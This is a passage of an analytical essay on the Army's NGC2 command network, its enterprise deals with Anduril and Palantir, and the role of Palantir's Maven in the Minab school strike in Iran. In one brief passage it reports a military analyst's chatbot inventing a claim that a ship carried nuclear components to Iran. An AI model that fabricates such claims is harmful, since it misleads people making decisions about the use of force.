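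The Army and the companies replied in October, after the memo leaked, but none of them argued that Chiulli had been wrong in September. Garciga said the memo had been part of a process that helped the Army rank and fix vulnerabilities. Anduril called the report "an outdated snapshot". A Palantir spokesperson said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which may be true but doesn't answer Chiulli's complaint about the assembled system.

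Defense One reporter Meghann Myers covered the dispute in a longer piece about the next field test, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), published in Washington Technology. She gave none of the memo's specific findings. She wrote that the company and the Army were "clarifying" that the problems had already been resolved, but offered no independent evidence for their claim. Her piece does include a useful explanation from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who said the company had simply turned on security features that Lattice already had but the first prototype hadn't included.

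Myers also quoted Army Undersecretary Michael Obadal as saying that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that staff should raise such concerns in conversation. She did not mention that Obadal had come from Anduril, whose product the memo criticized. He is right that a conversation is faster, but a memo leaves a record that auditors and Congress can read later. Without this one, the public would probably never have heard about the flaws.

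The Army says it has tightened its checks. An Army official told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defenses alongside the field tests. In one recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it while staff investigated. These steps address the memo's complaint about unchecked applications fairly directly. The officials gave less detail about who can now see which data, and all of this evidence comes from the Army, which wants the program to succeed.

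An early version of the tablet software also made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once. An early field test quickly reveals this sort of problem, which a written requirement would probably miss, so the example counts in favor of the Army's approach.

### The decision to expand

In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division ran NGC2 on more than 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack. Anduril says the system cut the time for artillery fire by 90 percent compared with older systems. The Army chose Anduril's data layer over Lockheed's in June, a month before a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert planned as the prototype's last test.

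Army leaders called the July exercise a success, although some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. The hardware coped so badly with the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, described NGC2 as "ready but not done". Officials decided to extend it to more units but conceded that some parts might not move forward, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In September, III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to replace an older network with it, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is next under Anduril's new contract.

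The most independent review so far came in August from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army needed better schedule and cost information before expanding the network. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but according to MeriTalk, it has no full estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost and no detailed schedule of which units will get it when. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 and $4 billion for 2027. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that even five years was too slow and that he wanted the system in every division in two or three.

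NGC2 is decent evidence for buying prototypes fast. The Army had something soldiers could use within about two months, and its own reviewer found the worst flaws while they were still fairly cheap to fix. The case for expanding just as fast is weaker, because a flaw in the finished network could affect most of the Army during a war, rather than one division in an exercise.

### Savings and dependence

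The Army justifies its enterprise agreements mainly by the money they save. Some savings are almost certain, since the Army no longer pays resellers' fees or negotiates the same terms dozens of times, but the amount is unclear. In its release on the Anduril deal, the Army promises "significant savings" without giving a figure. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, wrote of the "potential" to save billions. The one precise number is an 88 percent reduction in the contracts the Army has to manage, which doesn't measure savings because one large contract can cost more than a hundred small ones.

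As of December 2026, no public document seems to show the Army's price for the same Palantir or Anduril product before its agreement with the company and now. Comparing the two prices would be the simplest way to document savings, though companies usually want their discounts kept confidential.

The discounts also give the Army a reason to concentrate its spending. Steckman said the government's overall discount grows as more federal offices buy through the Anduril agreement. This is good value if the offices would have chosen Anduril anyway. But a rival with a slightly better product now has to beat a discounted price, and an office that wants to try it may have to negotiate a new contract when it could order Anduril's product from a list. Palantir described a similar problem in 2016, when it persuaded Judge Horn that losing one Army contract would probably shut it out for at least five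 years.

The Army says these agreements don't replace competition, a point Moyer made about Palantir and the Army repeated in the Anduril release. The NGC2 data layer gives this some support, because the Army chose Anduril only after Lockheed had spent months building an alternative. Companies can also still compete to supply the applications. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the Army announced $93.6 million in awards to nine companies in October. One is part of General Dynamics, a much older contractor that will build on a foundation led by Anduril.

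Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system. That is easy for Anduril to accept because it leads the shared data layer, which would be hard to replace. The Army can switch to a better planning application without much trouble, but replacing the data layer would mean reconnecting every application, sensor and weapon that relies on it. This gets harder with each unit that joins.

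The Army had an alternative to Anduril's data layer for about a year, while Lockheed tested its own with the 25th Infantry Division. Lockheed will still lead that division's wider system, but the two designs are due to converge under the June award. Williams (2026) reported in the Defense One article *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end* that the Army wanted the two divisions in sync by the end of 2026. Once they share Anduril's data layer, the Army will have no competing version in use to fall back on if Anduril raises its prices or the software falls short.

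## The Maven Smart System and the choice of targets

While the Army was still trying out NGC2 in exercises, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already using Palantir's Maven Smart System in a war. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and one of the buildings US forces hit that day was a school. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank that drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

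### From drone video to a program of record

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, under a Marine colonel named Drew Cukor. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and software could scan it first and flag objects of interest. Google was an early technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards, and the Maven Smart System, a later product of the project, runs on Palantir's platform.

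Defense One's March 2026 analysis, *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, wrongly says that "Google designed Maven". The Pentagon created the project, and Google supplied some of the technology. The error makes Maven sound like a commercial product that the military adopted.

In February 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, calls this the US military's first public statement of its kind about individual strikes. That May, the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The contract opened Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

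Defense One did not mention this contract. It suggested that a smaller contract from September 2024, potentially worth nearly $100 million, had "evidently" paid for Maven's new functions, but cited no evidence for the link. In 2025 the Pentagon raised Maven's contract ceiling to more than $1 billion.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Feinberg also put the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in charge of Maven. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

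### How Maven fits into targeting

Defense One's March analysis reduces Maven to three functions: generating targets, matching them with munitions, and assessing the damage afterwards. To show where these belong, it borrows a six-step account of military targeting from Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. They also keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
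3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for individual units.

Defense One says only that Maven shortens "at least some" of these steps. The functions it lists seem to fall under the second and third, except damage assessment, which comes after all six. CSIS describes planning tools and a way for users to order strikes, which suggests that Maven also helps with the last two steps. Neither account describes software doing the lawyer's job.

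In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, software labels a possible target in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the target, and Maven ranks the available aircraft or weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. By 2024, CENTCOM's version used 179 data sources.

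A demonstration like this shows the software at its most useful, finding mobile targets. For a fixed site such as a military base, Maven may rely on a record written years ago, in which case its output can only be as good as that record.

### Claude and its possible replacements

Maven gained access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users query data in ordinary language. Defense One called Claude an add-on because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model, and because, according to Joshi, Claude helps the other parts of the system work together rather than recommending targets directly.

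The first reason is sound, but the second is less certain because The Decoder, relaying earlier reports, wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day. CSIS's account falls between the two. A former Maven technology chief said language models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. An unnamed intelligence official credited the models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If that is roughly right, Maven could run without Claude but would be much slower.

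In early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which required the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using it within six months. In August, a federal judge permanently blocked the label, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026). The ruling removes an obstacle to using Claude but doesn't require the Pentagon to keep using it.

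Public reporting doesn't establish which language models Maven uses now. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish whose models, if any, would run in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work, so any replacement was probably slow. In September, Defense One mentioned tools from OpenAI, xAI and Google, but those are on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal separate from Maven.

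### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Defense One gave the death toll as 175 without giving a source. The figure came from Iranian state media, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Torpey's later *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

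The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base next door. According to Just Security, sometime between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, and the school got three public entrances of its own. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers reportedly used those records to set the coordinates without checking them against current imagery.

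Defense One's main conclusion from that missing check was that "the speed of target acquisition overwhelmed the ability to verify targets". This doesn't follow, because officers may also skip a check when they trust the record or think somebody else has done it. The record had been wrong for about a decade, and for most of that time there was no war to rush anyone. Officers who trusted it would have hit the same building even if they had worked slowly. Lawfare compares Minab with earlier mistaken US strikes, including one in 2015, two years before Project Maven existed.

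Other early reports also suggested that AI was probably not the cause. Officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be responsible and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the base had probably been on a target list that CENTCOM had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the last day or two before the strike. But they were describing how the process normally works, which is weak evidence of what happened that week.

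Later findings explained the outdated record and partly supported Defense One. In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst's remarks went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so they never reached the people who planned the strike. If anything, this helps Palantir's case, because Maven is meant to connect separate systems.

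In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review, citing officials familiar with it. According to Torpey's summary of the Bloomberg report, the officials said some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, though it's unclear why they thought it would. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, which left less time for further confirmation.

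The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm prevention teams by roughly 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No one on these teams looked at the Minab site before the strike.

The school was on the list because of the old record, and haste, misplaced trust in Maven and the staff cuts help explain why nobody removed it. Defense One was right that speed contributed, but in March it had little evidence for this beyond the strike itself, and it treated speed as the whole explanation.

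United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Their finding doesn't depend on how much Maven contributed.

The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own account of the Iran school strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had held up a related review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

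Without that report, outsiders can't tell whether the school would have been a first-day target if planners had not used Maven. They also don't know what Maven showed the people who approved the strike, or whether a language model handled the record. Even the full report may not answer these questions, because the US military says it can't tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning, according to Airwars.

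### What human approval involves

Adm. Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, gave the official position in March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Shield AI's Brandon Tseng says much the same about his company's products. Pentagon policy makes an exception for some autonomous weapons, so Defense One overstated it in writing that the policy requires humans to select all targets. The policy directive covers weapons but not the use and testing of AI more generally, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

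The case for Maven is mostly that it saves labor. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor said analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University.

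These gains are impressive, but they measure output, not accuracy. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for a hundred times as many targets. Strikes could still become safer if staff used the time saved to check targets. In Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the gain to strike more targets, hitting over 13,000 in the first 38 days. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

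Former commanders mostly want to keep the software. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favors using AI to help select targets because it can go through data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told the same outlet that AI should be limited to "supporting the kill chain" and should not control it. Minab challenges this distinction, because no report suggests that the software took control there, but the officials said that relying on its support contributed to the deaths. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

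Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, though, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. By November it was using civilian protection as a selling point. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the company's challenge in a divided Washington.

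A check like this might well have saved the school. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, and the school was on Google Maps. But the only public evidence that the new features work is a secondhand statement that they have caught some anomalies. The features could also encourage the mistake officials described at CENTCOM, since users who know that Maven checks for stale records may check less carefully themselves.

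Critics also want changes to the procedure around the software. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that US forces had earlier improved their targeting by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on civilians nearby. Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objected that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Restoring the teams looks easier, since the military had them until recently and they do the kind of check nobody made at Minab. A mandatory pause would be much harder to get from commanders in the middle of a war.

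Language models add a different risk because they can invent information. In September a report described a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. That month, three senators demanded investigations into military AI failures and warned about both unreliable data and AI-generated falsehoods, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Keeping records up to date would help with unreliable data but not with AI-generated falsehoods.

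### Maven outside targeting

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, published in September 2026, describes the system's spread into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. Its source is a conference speech by Stanley, who said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. He said the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around its munitions stocks over the next 90 days. He also said the Pentagon would rather license software than own it. Licensing spares the Pentagon from developing the software, but it adds to the dependence on Palantir already created by the Army's $10 billion agreement with the company.

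The headline is stronger than the evidence supports. At another conference that month, Stanley said the military was "really good" at tactical uses but not at understanding its "entire data architecture" or connecting its supply chains. CSET's case studies of ammunition resupply and air planning suggest this is because much of the necessary data sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, and getting it is a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

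The September article is a straightforward news report that quotes only Stanley. It mentions the "lightning-quick" strikes on Iran but not Minab, although Defense One had built an analysis around the school there six months earlier. The March piece is far more skeptical and uses more sources, but most are other outlets' reports, and it has no interviews of its own. Its diagram of Maven comes from Forecast International, GovExec's market-research firm. Near the end, it advises defense suppliers to note the demand for technologies that serve such systems.

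The softer tone in September more likely came from a reporter covering a speech without calling anyone else than from a change in Defense One's policy toward Palantir. In August, Defense One had run a pointed story from Washington Technology, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026). It noted that a memo telling agencies to find uses for Palantir's software did not mention the justifications required for buying without competition.

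James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. The figure doesn't show how many of them choose targets or how often they use the system, but it suggests how many offices would have to retrain if the Pentagon replaced it.

NATO allies use Maven too. Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. The $300 million deal covers every branch of the Polish military, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, even as other Europeans look for ways to rely less on American defense technology. If Palantir takes the same view of responsibility in Poland as it does in the United States, Poland will be responsible for keeping the target records accurate.
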